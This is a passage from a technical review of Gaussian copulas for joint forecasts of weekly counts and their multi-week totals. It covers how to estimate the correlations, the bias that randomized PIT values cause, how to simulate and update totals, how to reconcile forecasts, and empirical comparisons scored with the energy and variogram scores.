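2. Put the values in a table with one row per origin and one column per horizon.
3. Correlate the columns.

A PIT value of 0.9 means the outcome was high relative to its forecast. PIT values, unlike raw errors, can be compared across forecast origins even if the forecasts had different means and spreads.

Each row must contain forecasts made at the same origin. Most systems store one-week-ahead errors from successive origins. In the autoregression above, those errors are the independent shocks, so a forecaster who used them to fill a row would estimate a correlation of 0 where 0.62 is needed. The forecasts should also be made without the data they are tested on, because a model's errors on the data used to fit it are typically too small.

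The correlation r between PIT values is slightly lower than the latent correlation, which is 2 sin(πr/6). Ghosh and Henderson used this conversion for uniform variables. For positive correlations, the two differ by at most 0.02. Applying Φ⁻¹ to each PIT value before correlating the columns avoids the conversion.

#### Tests on economic data

*Density forecast transformations*, by Mogliani and Odendahl, is the most direct study of this method. It combines monthly or quarterly forecasts into quarterly or annual ones, and compares a Gaussian copula with the assumption that horizons are independent. Mogliani and Odendahl use the rank correlations of the PIT values as the entries of R and call them the maximum-likelihood estimate. This is not strictly correct, because their own formula relating rank correlations to the entries of R contains the arcsine conversion, but the difference is too small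 to matter here.

In their simulations, quarterly growth depended on its own previous value, with a coefficient of 0.1, 0.4 or 0.7, and on a second variable that the forecasting models left out. The shocks were normal, skewed, or skewed with heavy tails. Each of the 500 repetitions used 200 quarters to fit the forecasting model and another 50 to estimate R.

Mogliani and Odendahl scored the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures the distance between a forecast distribution and the outcome, and a version that gives more weight to the tails. With the two larger coefficients, the copula improved the CRPS by about 3% to 7% and the tail-weighted score by about 5% to 15%. With a coefficient of 0.1, the copula did slightly worse than independence in comparisons with the ideal forecast, which they attribute to error in estimating R. Using 25, 50, 100 or 200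 quarters to estimate R made little difference, although 25 was slightly worse.

One year ahead, the copula was clearly better than a regression that forecasts the annual average directly from its own past, because the regression makes poor use of the most recent quarters. At two or more years ahead, the two methods did about equally well.

The table shows the improvement over independence in their three applications to US data.

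| Target | Evaluation | CRPS | Tail-weighted CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly growth in 101 monthly series | 1,300 forecasting exercises | up to about 5% | up to about 10% |
| Annual average inflation | 37 years | 9% | 21% |
| Annual average GDP growth | 14 years | 2.5% | 2.3% |

Assuming independence failed badly for the 2001 and 2011 inflation forecasts, giving the actual outcomes a probability of zero. But those monthly forecasts were for inflation over the preceding year, so neighbouring months shared eleven of their twelve monthly price changes and were necessarily strongly correlated. Weekly counts seldom overlap like this. The GDP application is closer to an ordinary forecasting problem, with rank correlations of 0.5 to 0.6 between adjacent quarters. However, its R was first estimated from only 32 PIT values per horizon, and its 14 annual forecasts were too few for a formal test.

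These results are good evidence that when dependence is strong, estimating it works better than ignoring it. They are weaker evidence for counts, because all the outcomes were continuous economic series. They include no comparison of different ways of estimating R.

### The problem with PIT values for counts

For counts, the forecaster has to randomize each PIT value within the jump of the distribution function. If the outcome is n, the randomized PIT value is

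V = F(n−1) + W · (F(n) − F(n−1)),

where W is uniform between 0 and 1. This works well for checking one horizon at a time.

However, correlating V across horizons gives correlation estimates that are biased towards zero. In the Gaussian copula, if the latent uniform for the first week is near the top of its interval, the one for the second week tends to be high within its interval too. But the forecaster draws a separate W for each week, which replaces this dependence with independent noise.

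For example, if two yes/no counts each have probability 1/2 and their latent correlation is 0.5, their latent uniforms have correlation 0.48. Randomizing preserves only the dependence between the midpoints of the intervals, 0.25 and 0.75. The counts have correlation 1/3, so the covariance of the midpoints is 0.25² × 1/3. Dividing by 1/12, the variance of a uniform variable, gives a correlation of 0.25. Converting this to a latent correlation gives an estimate of 0.26 instead of 0.5, and using more past forecasts would not correct the error.

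| Marginal of both counts | True latent correlation | Estimate from randomized PIT values |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, probability 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.26 |
| Running example | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| Poisson, mean 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.07 |

The bias is negligible for the weekly counts in the running example, whose intervals are narrow, but it removes most of the correlation between rare counts. Averaging over many random draws does not help, because each draw has the same bias. A variant that needs less computation fixes W at one half. According to *A Review of Multivariate Distributions for Count Data*, Kazianka and Pilz proposed this as a simple approximation to the likelihood. Fixing W removes the noise but still ignores the dependence inside the intervals, and in the yes/no example it gives about 0.35.

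Genest and Neslehova tested a similar remedy by simulation. They drew 10,000 samples of 100 pairs of Poisson counts with means 1 and 2, joined by a Clayton copula, which ties low values together more strongly than high ones. The copula's dependence parameter was 2, which corresponds to a Kendall's tau of 0.5. For each sample, they calculated tau and estimated the parameter as the value that would produce that tau.

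| Data and version of tau | Average estimate (true value 2) |
|---|---|
| Underlying uniforms, which a forecaster never sees | 2.04 |
| Counts, ordinary tau | 1.26 |
| Counts plus uniform noise, ordinary tau | 1.27 |
| Counts, tau-b (a correction for ties) | 2.21 |
| Counts, tau from untied pairs only | 4.36 |

Adding noise left the bias unchanged and made the estimates more variable. Fitting the Clayton copula to the noisy data by maximum likelihood was worse, with a mean squared error of 1.34, against 0.60 for ordinary tau. The estimate from tau-b was fairly close, but it was also biased, and its accuracy depends on the marginals. The experiment used one small-count setting and a different copula, so the exact numbers do not apply to a Gaussian forecast, but dependence inside the intervals is lost there too.

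Zito and Kowal (2025), in *A dynamic copula model for probabilistic forecasting of non-Gaussian multivariate time series*, require only that a week with a higher count has a higher latent normal, and leave the order of tied weeks free. Their algorithm draws the latent normals jointly, using the current estimate of the dependence instead of adding independent noise, and then updates that estimate. On monthly crime counts from New South Wales, the model gave better probabilistic forecasts than several popular alternatives.

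### Maximum likelihood

The likelihood uses the intervals directly. For each past origin, a candidate R gives a probability to the counts that actually occurred:

P(a_h < Z_h ≤ b_h for every h), where a_h = Φ⁻¹(F_h(n_h − 1)) and b_h = Φ⁻¹(F_h(n_h)).

This is the probability of a box, as in the earlier calculation for particular counts. The forecaster adds the logarithms of these probabilities over past origins and chooses the R that maximizes the sum.

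In the yes/no example, the estimate of the latent correlation is sin(π(m − 1/2)), where m is the share of past forecasts in which the two outcomes matched. If the latent correlation is 0.5, the outcomes match two-thirds of the time in the long run, and the formula returns 0.5, whereas randomized PIT values from the same data give 0.26.

If every pair of weeks has the same positive latent correlation ρ, the box probability is a single integral:

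∫ φ(x) · Π_h [Φ((b_h − √ρ x)/√(1−ρ)) − Φ((a_h − √ρ x)/√(1−ρ))] dx,

where φ(x) is now the standard normal density. The variable x is a shared normal factor, and the weeks are independent once its value is known. A forecaster can evaluate this on a grid of values of ρ and plot the result, which shows how much the data say about ρ as well as the best estimate. Successive origins share outcomes, so the usual standard errors from this likelihood will be too small.

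#### Do counts contain enough information?

Many copulas can fit the same distribution of counts, but within the Gaussian family, each pair's joint distribution corresponds to only one latent correlation. *Multivariate time series models for mixed data* (2021) confirms that the correlations are identified even if every series is binary, and proves that maximum likelihood estimates converge to the true values under its conditions. *Multivariate Count Time Series Modelling* (2021) describes estimation of the copula parameter as largely unexplored for models that instead use the copula to join waiting times between events.

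An estimator that converges with unlimited data may not give a useful estimate from a short record. If two Poisson counts each have mean 0.1 and their latent correlation is 0.5, both are positive in about 3 of 100 past forecasts, compared with about 1 in 100 if they are independent. A forecaster with only 100 past forecasts could easily mistake one case for the other.

Trivedi and Zimmer (2017), in *A Note on Identification of Bivariate Copulas for Discrete Count Data*, studied this problem with simulated samples of 100 and 2,500 pairs of Poisson counts. They were motivated by health data such as annual hospital discharges, which average 0.085 per person in one US survey. Maximum likelihood did not recover the true dependence when the means were very small and the same for everyone. When the means depended on an observed variable, it estimated the Gaussian correlation accurately, even at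 the smallest means tested. Accurate estimates for the Clayton and Gumbel copulas, which are both asymmetric, required the larger samples.

An observed variable helps because it moves the thresholds a_h and b_h, so the data provide information about the copula at more points. The thresholds often vary across past forecasts anyway, because the forecast means change from one origin to the next. However, the experiments used two counts and a correctly specified marginal model, so they do not guarantee good estimates of a whole matrix from imperfect forecasts.

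Likelihood estimation can also use more of the information in the data than simpler methods do. For a single count series, *Latent Gaussian Count Time Series* (2018) reports that approximate likelihood estimates were in some cases more accurate than estimates obtained by matching autocovariances.

#### Current software

Nguyen (2026), in *Gaussian and Student-t Copula Models for Count Time Series*, documents gctsc, an R package whose current version dates from July 2026. It fits Gaussian copulas to a single count series with Poisson, negative binomial, binomial or several other marginals. It has three main ways to approximate the box probability:

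- GHK draws the latent normals one at a time within their bounds.
- TMET adjusts the sampling distribution to make the simulated probability more accurate.
- CE smooths the counts and needs no simulation.

The package guide, *Gaussian Copula Time Series Models for Count Data*, reports log-likelihoods of −689.4 with TMET and −689.5 with GHK in an example with 300 simulated counts.

The package models dependence with an autoregressive moving-average process, which adds direct effects of recent shocks to the autoregression above. It doesn't estimate a separate correlation for each pair of horizons. The fitted process describes the latent series over the whole record, so a forecaster still has to derive the error correlations from it.

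The guide's example with real data shows how much this matters. It fits a negative binomial model with a seasonal mean to 1,000 weekly counts of *Campylobacter* infections, a common cause of food poisoning, in a German district. The latent process has an autoregressive coefficient of 0.988 and a moving-average coefficient of −0.915, which imply a latent autocorrelation of 0.24 at a lag of one week and 0.23 at four weeks. But if the forecaster knew the past latent values, the first two forecast errors would have a correlation of only 0.07, because most of the autocorrelation comes from a slowly changing level that the forecaster could already work out from those values. Past counts determine the latent values only to within an interval, so the appropriate correlation is somewhat higher.

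### Working back from past totals

A forecaster who mainly needs the total can estimate one average correlation from the errors of past totals. Let σ_h be the standard deviation of the forecast for horizon h, and let V be the variance of the errors in past totals. Setting every count correlation to ρ̄ in the variance formula and solving gives

ρ̄ = (V − Σσ_h²) / ((Σσ_h)² − Σσ_h²).

In the running example, Σσ_h² is 48 and (Σσ_h)² is 192. If the forecast errors for past four-week totals have a standard deviation of 10, V is 100 and ρ̄ is 52/144 = 0.36. The link function converts this to a latent correlation of 0.39. If the forecast spreads differ between origins, the forecaster can replace V with the squared error of each origin's total, then sum the numerators and denominators separately over the origins before dividing.

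Saoud and colleagues recommend measuring V directly for setting safety stocks. In their simulations and in data from a US retailer, this came closer to the intended service levels than multiplying the one-step variance by the number of periods or summing the variances for each horizon. Converting V into a correlation goes beyond their recommendation and lets the forecaster keep the weekly marginals and answer questions about the whole path.

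The estimate is imprecise in short records. With 25 separate four-week totals, or about two years of data, the standard error of V is about 28% for normal errors and larger for skewed ones. A V of 100 could easily be 72 or 128, which correspond to correlations of 0.17 and 0.56.

The method also treats any difference between V and Σσ_h² as correlation. If the weekly forecasts are too narrow, V will exceed Σσ_h² even when the weeks are independent. A constant bias in the weekly means has a similar effect if V is an average of squared errors. The forecaster should therefore first compare the weekly errors with the weekly σ_h, and correct the marginals if the two disagree.

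### Structures for short records

A full matrix for d weekly horizons has d(d−1)/2 correlations, or 6 for four weeks, 78 for thirteen and 1,326 for a year. With 50 independent past forecasts and a true correlation of 0.5, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.1. Mogliani and Odendahl found that estimation error could outweigh the benefit of the copula when dependence was weak, so a forecaster with a short record should usually estimate fewer parameters.

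The simplest structure gives every pair of horizons the same latent correlation. It suits forecasts whose main uncertainty is the level of the series, because an error in the level affects all weeks alike. With d horizons, the matrix is valid for any common correlation from −1/(d−1) to 1. If the weekly variances are equal, the variance of the total depends on the count correlations only through their average, so this structure can get the spread of the total right even if the correlations differ between pairs. It is less suitable for questions about order, such as how long a run of busy weeks will last.

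A second structure lets the correlation decay with distance, as r^|h−k|. This suits disturbances that fade over a few weeks. The autoregressive error formula also has a single parameter, and is more appropriate when the marginal forecasts make good use of the latest value. If there is both an uncertain level and a fading disturbance, the forecaster can use

w + (1−w) r^|h−k|,

where w is the share of the latent variance that comes from the level. This is a weighted average of two valid matrices, so it is also valid. Averaging an estimated matrix with one of these simple structures works for the same reason, and it reduces the noise in the individual estimates.

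Several series need correlations between series as well as between horizons. Forecasts for ten products over four weeks involve 40 counts and 780 pairs. A product structure sets the latent correlation between product i in week h and product j in week k to

A_ij · B_hk,

where A is a correlation matrix for the products and B is one for the weeks. It needs 45 + 6 = 51 correlations. If two products have correlation 0.5 and two weeks have correlation 0.6, sales of one product in the first of those weeks have a latent correlation of 0.3 with sales of the other in the second. The combined matrix is valid whenever A and B are. To simulate from it, the forecaster fills a ten-by-four table E with independent normals and computes L_A E L_Bᵀ, where L_A and L_B are the Cholesky factors of A and B.

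This structure gives all the products the same pattern of correlation over time. It also cannot represent one product leading another, because the correlation between product 1 this week and product 2 next week must equal the correlation between product 2 this week and product 1 next week.

With thousands of series, even A is too large to estimate freely. *High-Dimensional Multivariate Forecasting with Low-Rank Gaussian Copula Processes* (Salinas, Bohlke-Schneider and colleagues, 2019) writes the covariance matrix as D + VVᵀ, where D is diagonal and V has a few columns, each representing a shared factor. With the ten factors used in the paper, its largest dataset, daily views of 2,000 Wikipedia pages, requires 22,000 numbers, compared with about 2 million for a full matrix. A neural network recalculates these numbers at every time step, so the correlations can change over time. A forecaster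 who uses this structure with fixed marginals has to rescale the matrix to have ones on its diagonal.

Most of the other methods here assume that R stays constant across forecast origins. An estimate from several years of forecasts averages over calm and turbulent periods, so it may understate the correlation when a shared shock is most likely.

### Reporting a range

The data often leave R uncertain, so forecasters should report results for several plausible matrices as well as for their best estimate. The table shows such results for the running example, with the same latent correlation between every pair of weeks and the copula applied directly to the counts.

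| Latent correlation | Count correlation | Standard deviation of the total | Chance that all four weeks are empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6.9 | 0.015% |
| 0.25 | 0.23 | 9.0 | 0.25% |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 10.7 | 1.1% |
| 0.75 | 0.72 | 12.3 | 3.1% |

The forecaster should test the range of average correlations that the evidence supports, using the interval from the likelihood plot or the standard error of V. The forecaster can also try a different correlation structure with the same average. If the evidence supports latent correlations from 0.25 to 0.75, the standard deviation of the total varies by a factor of about 1.4 over that range, which may not change an order for stock. But the chance of four empty weeks varies by a factor of about 12, so a decision that depends on it needs either more data or knowledge of why the weekly counts are correlated.

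## Forecasting the total over several periods

Once the forecaster has the marginals and R, the distribution of the total takes three steps:

1. Draw many paths, using either the quantile transform or joined rates.
2. Add up the counts in each path.
3. Treat the sums as a sample from the forecast distribution of the total. The share of sums above 30 estimates the probability of more than 30 events. The smallest sum that at least 95% of the sums do not exceed estimates the 95% quantile.

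A forecast of the total should add the weekly counts before computing quantiles. In the running example, the 95% quantile of each weekly count is 11. Adding these over four weeks gives 44, which is the 95% quantile of the total only if the weeks are comonotone. If they are independent, the quantile is 29. Adding the weekly medians gives 12, which is too low if the weeks are independent, because the median total is then 15.

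With M paths, an estimated probability p has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/M). For a probability of 5%, this is about 0.2 percentage points with 10,000 paths and 0.7 with 1,000. The standard error of a quantile also depends on M, and is larger where fewer totals lie near the quantile. If the weekly counts have correlation 0.5, the 95% quantile of the total has a standard error of about 0.4 events with 10,000 paths and 1.3 with 1,000.

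These are typical errors, and an unlucky sample can produce larger ones. Huang (2026), in *Deep Negative Binomial Autoregression for Sparse Spatio-Temporal Counts*, proves a bound on the error. With 10,000 independent paths, there is at least a 95% chance that a simulated 95% interval contains at least 92.3% of the forecast distribution. With 1,000 paths, the guaranteed coverage falls to 86.4%.

Huang also reduces the noise in single-week forecasts by averaging known distributions over the paths instead of counting simulated outcomes. The same method works for a total when the copula joins the rates. Given a path's four rates, its total is Poisson with a rate equal to their sum, so the forecaster can average these Poisson distributions without drawing counts.

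### The four-week total in the running example

| | Independent | Count correlation 0.5 (approximate) | One shared rate | Comonotone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 6.9 | 11.0 | 12.0 | 13.9 |
| 5% quantile | 6 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Median | 15 | 14 | 13 | 12 |
| 95% quantile | 29 | 37 | 39 | 44 |
| Chance of more than 29 events | 4.1% | 11% | 12.7% | 14.3% |

Three of the columns are exact. The total of four independent weeks is negative binomial with mean 16 and size 8. If the weeks share one rate, the total is still negative binomial with mean 16, but its size is 2. The comonotone total is four times a single week's count.

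The quantiles and the probability for a count correlation of 0.5 come from a gamma approximation. At that correlation the total has mean 16 and variance 120. A gamma distribution with the same mean and variance has shape 16²/120 = 2.13 and scale 120/16 = 7.5, and its 95% quantile is about 37. The approximation ignores everything about the copula except the correlation. It is close in the exact cases, giving 28.8, 39.4 and 43.3 where the true quantiles are 29, 39 and 44. It is also close for the forecast that is comonotone with probability one half and independent otherwise, which has the same count correlation of 0.5 and an exact 95% quantile of 36. A forecaster who has chosen a copula should simulate from it, but the gamma calculation is a good way to catch mistakes in the simulation code.

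Suppose a shop holds 29 units because its planner assumed independent weeks and wanted a 5% risk of running out. If the count correlation is 0.5, the risk is about 11%. The mean is 16 in every column, and the median falls as the dependence increases, so a planner who looks only at central forecasts will not notice the higher risk.

### Updating the rest of the total after the first week

When the first week's count arrives, the copula implies a new forecast for the other three. A count of n confines Z₁ to the interval between Φ⁻¹(F(n−1)) and Φ⁻¹(F(n)), and the forecaster can simulate the rest of the path as follows:

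1. Draw V uniformly between F(n−1) and F(n), and set Z₁ = Φ⁻¹(V).
2. Draw the other latent normals from their distribution given Z₁. If every latent correlation is ρ, each has mean ρZ₁ and variance 1−ρ², and each pair has covariance ρ−ρ².
3. Convert them to counts with the original quantile functions, and add the observed count to their sum.

For example, suppose the first week brings 8 events and the latent correlation is 0.5. Since F(7) = 0.857 and F(8) = 0.896, Z₁ lies between 1.07 and 1.26. The other latent normals then have a mean of about 0.58 instead of 0, and a variance of 0.75. The expected count in each remaining week rises from 4 to just under 6, and the expected sum of those three weeks from 12 to about 17.9. By the gamma approximation, the 95% quantile of that sum rises from about 28 to 33. Adding the 8 events already observed gives a 95% quantile of 41 for the four-week total.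 If the weeks were independent, the expected sum of the remaining three would stay at 12 and its 95% quantile would be 23.

If the first week's count is zero, the forecaster learns only that Z₁ is at or below −1.22. The expected sum of the other three weeks then falls to about 5, compared with 12 under independence and 4 if all the weeks share one rate.

The same idea works when several counts are known. Burger and colleagues note in their trial data that those counts need not be consecutive. *Bayesian Gaussian Copula Factor Models for Mixed Data* (2011) describes two ways to do the calculation. The simpler way is to draw complete paths and keep those that match the observed counts, but this soon becomes wasteful because few paths match several counts. In the running example with latent correlation 0.5, about 390 of 10,000 paths have 8 events in the first week, and about 40 of those have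 6 in the second.

The other way is to draw the observed weeks' latent normals from a truncated multivariate normal distribution, which keeps each one inside its interval. The forecaster must draw them jointly, because choosing a position in each interval independently would lose part of the dependence, for the same reason that randomized PIT values do.

If the copula joins the rates, the forecaster can weight each simulated path by the Poisson probability of the observed count given that path's first rate. The observed count doesn't restrict the first rate to an interval, because any positive rate can produce any count.

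If the forecasting model has already used the first week's count to produce new marginals for weeks 2 to 4, updating through the copula as well would use the same information twice. The next step is then an ordinary simulation from the new forecast origin. Updating through the copula is useful between model runs, or to see in advance how a bad first week would change the outlook.

### When a separate forecast of the total disagrees

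A firm may also have a direct forecast of the four-week total, for example from a model fitted to past totals. The right response depends on how this forecast differs from the one implied by the joint forecast.

If the direct forecast of the total and the total implied by the joint forecast have the same mean but different spreads, the joint forecast's dependence may be wrong. The forecaster can solve the variance formula for the average correlation, as with the errors of past totals. But if the direct forecast is narrower only because it uses better information, changing R hides the reason for the difference.

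If the means differ, no choice of R can reconcile them, because the weekly means fix the mean of the total. One of the forecasts has to change, but it is worth looking for a cause first, such as a promotion that only one model accounts for.

*Probabilistic Reconciliation of Count Time Series* (2022) proposes a way to combine forecasts of the individual counts with a direct forecast of their total. The method builds a joint distribution from the individual forecasts, then conditions it on the forecast of the total as if that forecast were new evidence. With simulated paths, the forecaster weights each path in proportion to the probability of the path's sum under the direct forecast. In tests on counts summed over time, the method was much more accurate than a reconciliation that assumed normal distributions.

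The weighting treats the two forecasts as independent evidence, which can make the combined forecast too confident. Suppose the copula gives the total a mean of 16 and the direct forecast gives it a mean of 22, both with a standard deviation of 11. If both were normal, the combined forecast would have a mean of 19 and a standard deviation of 7.8. That standard deviation would be reasonable if the two forecasts had independent errors, but most of the extra precision would be false if they came from the same sales history.

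If the direct forecast has the better record for totals, the forecaster can weight the paths so that their total matches it exactly. Each path's weight is the probability of its sum under the direct forecast, divided by the probability of that sum under the copula. The total then follows the direct forecast, and the copula determines only how the total is spread over the weeks. The drawback is that the marginals change. In this example, each weekly mean rises from 4 to 5.5.

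Another method learns the adjustment from past forecasts. *Discrete forecast reconciliation* (2023) trains its reconciliation weights on forecasts of periods not used to fit the models, and it reconciles large sets of series a few at a time. It outperformed simple top-down and bottom-up methods in simulations that included totals over time. It needs a longer record than the weighting methods, but the forecaster does not have to decide in advance how much the two forecasts overlap.

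### Simulating forward one period at a time

The main alternative to a copula is step-by-step simulation, which feeds each simulated count back into the model before drawing the next. The dependence between weeks comes from the model, so there is no R to choose. Brooks, Farrow and colleagues built influenza forecasts this way from estimates of week-to-week change in *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions* (2018).

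Huang's model is a recent version for counts. Each week's count is negative binomial, and a neural network calculates the distribution's mean and size parameter from recent counts in the same place, its neighbours and the whole country. Huang used the model to forecast four diseases in Japan's 47 prefectures one to four weeks ahead, with 1,000 paths for each forecast.

Without the copula, forecasting H periods with M paths takes up to M × H model runs, or 40,000 for four weeks and 10,000 paths. The copula needs one model run, after which each path requires only a few normal draws. The difference matters little for Huang's small network, but a lot for large pretrained models. It was also large for the 14-day sales total that Lavine and colleagues forecast.

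In step-by-step simulation, an error in the first week's distribution carries into later weeks. Huang bounds the largest error in the probability of any event along the path, and shows that this bound grows with the square root of the horizon rather than in proportion to it. If the model is equally accurate at each step, the bound for four weeks is twice the bound for one week. The proof adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergence over the steps, then takes a square root to convert it to an error in probabilities. The result covers four-week totals because a total is a function of the path. It assumes that the negative binomial form is right and that places are independent given the past.

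A copula has no such chain, because the marginal for week four does not depend on what the simulation drew for week two. Its errors come from the marginals and from R. An error in R adds up over pairs of weeks. If every count correlation is 0.6 instead of 0.5, the standard deviation of the total in the running example is about 6% higher over four weeks and about 8% higher over 13 weeks.

The evidence on which is more accurate is mixed. Baron and colleagues found that copula paths had better marginals than step-by-step paths at long horizons. But a version of Huang's network that forecast each horizon directly was worse than step-by-step simulation at every horizon. The results probably differ because the models were built for different tasks. Huang's network was trained to predict one week from real counts, and the simulation uses one-week forecasts. The pretrained models in Baron and colleagues'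 test predict many steps at once, and sampling them one step at a time doesn't use that ability.

Step-by-step simulation still misses the dependence between prefectures within a week if it draws them independently, as Huang's model does. The model's forecasts of national totals were too narrow. One week ahead, the 95% intervals for the national count contained 83% of outcomes for syphilis, 86% for a severe form of *E. coli* infection, 81% for legionellosis and 92% for amebiasis. Part of the shortfall came from public holidays, when reporting dropped everywhere at once. In weeks with a holiday, the syphilis interval contained the outcome only 41% of the time.

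The rest came from small correlations between the prefectures' forecast errors, which averaged 0.01 to 0.03 per pair. But with 47 places of equal variance, a correlation of 0.02 between every pair multiplies the variance of the total by 1 + 46 × 0.02 = 1.92. When Huang widened the national forecasts by a factor estimated from earlier weeks, they contained 92% to 96% of outcomes. A copula that joined the prefectures' draws within each week would address the same problem without changing the forecast for each prefecture's next week.

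### Early use in epidemic forecasting

Epidemiologists joined weekly forecasts with Gaussian copulas well before pretrained forecasting models existed. In *Infectious disease prediction with kernel conditional density estimation*, Ray, Sakrejda and colleagues (2017) forecast the timing and size of a season's peak, which depend on the whole sequence of weeks. They estimated a separate distribution for each remaining week, giving more weight to past weeks that resembled the present, and then joined these distributions with a copula whose latent correlation depended only on the number of weeks between them. They fitted a separate copula for each possible number of remaining weeks.

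They tested the method on weekly counts of dengue fever in San Juan, Puerto Rico, with 19 seasons for fitting and four for testing. They used the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome, so higher is better. For the size of the peak, the best of their four versions averaged −1.28 in forecasts made before the peak. A standard seasonal time series model scored −1.36, an established epidemic model −1.60, and equal probabilities for all outcomes −2.40. The copula forecast therefore gave the actual outcome about 37% more probability, on average, than the epidemic model did.

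They also forecast a US influenza index, a continuous variable giving the weighted share of doctor visits for flu-like illness. For this index, the seasonal time series model predicted both the size and the timing of the peak better on average, but did badly in the season with the highest peak.

Ray and Reich (2017), in *Prediction of infectious disease epidemics via weighted density ensembles*, used the same construction for one of their three models of US influenza. They drew 100,000 paths for each forecast and recorded the week when the season started, the peak week and the peak size. They fitted the models to 14 seasons and tested them on five. Combinations of the three models performed about as well as the best single model and were more consistent from season to season.

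These studies showed that the method was practical for a real public health problem. They provide little evidence of how much the copula contributed, because neither tested a version that treated the weeks as independent. The dengue forecasts for single weeks were already better than the alternatives, which would help the peak forecasts under almost any copula.

### Scores for joint forecasts

Isolating the copula's contribution requires a score that is sensitive to dependence. The CRPS (continuous ranked probability score), which Mogliani and Odendahl used, scores a forecast of a single number. When computed from simulated values, it is the average distance between a simulated value and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two simulated values. Lower scores are better, so the subtraction gives a forecast credit for spread.

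The **energy score** extends this to whole paths. It treats a four-week path as a point in four dimensions and uses ordinary straight-line distance:

ES = (average distance from a path to the outcome) − ½ (average distance between two paths).

For each pair of horizons i and j, the **variogram score** takes the square root of the actual difference, √|yᵢ − yⱼ|, subtracts the average of the same quantity over the simulated paths, and squares the result. It then sums these squares over the pairs. If neighbouring weeks move together in reality but not in the forecast, the simulated differences are too large and the score is poor.

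The two yes/no counts from earlier show how differently these scores respond. Suppose the true latent correlation is 0.5, so the counts differ one time in three. Two forecasters use the correct marginals, but one uses the correct copula and the other assumes independence. The table gives their expected scores.

| Score | Independence | Correct copula | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variogram score | 0.250 | 0.222 | 11.1% |
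| Energy score | 0.427 | 0.419 | 1.9% |
| CRPS of the total | 0.458 | 0.444 | 3.0% |

How large the same correction looks depends on the score. Most of the energy score comes from uncertainty about each count, which no copula can remove, so a small percentage improvement in that score can still reflect a real gain.

The variogram score uses only differences between weeks, so adding the same amount to every week's forecast changes the total but not the score. For example, the paths 3, 0, 7, 5 and 13, 10, 17, 15 have identical differences, but their totals are 15 and 55. A forecaster who cares about the total should score it directly.

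### Tests on pretrained forecasting models

Baron and colleagues tested a Gaussian copula on monthly, daily and other series from four public collections, with three pretrained models. The latent correlation between steps i and j was ρ^|i−j|, where ρ was the measured correlation between neighbouring values of the series. The copula paths generally matched or beat step-by-step paths from the same model on the variogram score. A small neural network that predicted the copula's parameters improved the paths further.

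The paper illustrates why joint forecasts matter with the 90th percentile of a three-step total, but its scores cover only single steps and pairs of steps. Its main comparison is also between two ways of producing dependence, so it does not measure how much either improves on forecasts that assume independence.

Choi and colleagues measured that gain directly on 14 tasks, including electricity equipment, weather, economic series and COVID-19 in the UK, using marginals from three pretrained models. In the main experiment they used rank reassignment, so the methods differed only in how they combined the same values into paths.

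One of the methods was the Schaake shuffle, which reorders simulated values to match the ranks in past data. Choi and colleagues cut each history into blocks as long as the forecast, and each block set the ranks for one path. The shuffle needs no correlation matrix and can copy patterns that a Gaussian copula cannot, but it needs a long history. The weekly COVID-19 tasks had 73 weeks of data and an eight-week forecast, which gives only 9 separate blocks. Allowing overlaps gives 66, so a set of 100 paths has to use some blocks more than once.

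The table shows the average improvement over independence with 100 paths.

| Method | Energy score | Variogram score between horizons | CRPS of the average | CRPS of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian copula across horizons | 2.7% | 21.6% | 10.3% | 24.6% |
| Gaussian copula across horizons and series | 2.5% | 21.6% | 6.6% | 26.1% |
| Schaake shuffle | 1.8% | 20.1% | 5.8% | 21.3% |

The copula across horizons improved both the energy score and the variogram score on all 14 tasks. Results were similar when Choi and colleagues drew paths directly instead of reassigning ranks.

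The "average" is the mean over all horizons and series, after putting the series on a common scale. For one series it would be the total divided by the number of periods, so this column is the closest the study comes to scoring a total. Choi and colleagues treat it as supplementary because a few tasks can dominate the percentages. For example, the copula across horizons and series worsened the score by 98% on one air quality task with only three forecasts per model. Without that task, its average improvement would be 14.6% instead of 6.6%. The copula across horizons alone improved the score on 13 of the 14 tasks, which is better evidence than the exact percentage.

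A rough value of the correlation worked almost as well as an estimated one. Fixing ρ at 0.9 for every series improved the variogram score by 20.3%, and estimating it from each series' history improved the score by 21.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Fixing ρ at 0.5 improved the score by only 7.3%, and fixing it at 0.99 by 14.6%.

Both studies took ρ from the correlation between neighbouring observations, which usually overstates the correlation between forecast errors. This seems to have done little harm here, possibly because many of the forecasts covered 24 or more steps, and the two correlations approach each other at long horizons. The same mistake could do more harm in a four-week forecast.

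More elaborate models of dependence have not yet shown a clear advantage over a simple copula. *PathFM* (2026) introduces a model that generates whole paths and compares it with several copulas added to the forecasts of pretrained models. Of these copulas, the simple one from Baron and colleagues performed best, ahead of a D-vine, which builds a joint distribution from a chain of two-variable copulas. The path model beat independent and comonotone paths, but its lead over the simple copula was too small to be conclusive.

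### Tests on counts and on totals

Most of this evidence concerns either counts or totals over time, not both. The table includes two studies described earlier, the soda forecasts of Lavine and colleagues and the economic forecasts of Mogliani and Odendahl.

| Study | Outcomes | Total over periods scored? | Copula compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray and colleagues, dengue | Weekly counts | No | Other models |
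| Ray and Reich, influenza | Continuous index | No | Other models |
| Baron and colleagues | Mixed series, treated as continuous | No | Step-by-step sampling |
| Choi and colleagues | Mixed series, treated as continuous | Nearly: average over horizons and series | Independence |
| Mogliani and Odendahl | Continuous economic series | Yes: annual averages | Independence |
| Lavine and colleagues | Daily sales counts | Yes: seven-day totals | Step-by-step simulation |

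Huang's study also deals with counts, but it forecasts disease without a copula and checks totals over places instead of weeks.

None of these studies compares a copula with independence on multi-week totals of counts, using count distributions as marginals. The nearest results are for new weekly COVID-19 figures in the UK, where Choi and colleagues' copula across horizons and series improved the CRPS of the average by 22.8%. Those outcomes were originally counts, but the forecasts were interpolated quantiles. The formula for the variance of a total gives good reason to expect a gain for counts wherever forecast errors are strongly correlated, but the forecaster has to measure the size of that gain in each application.

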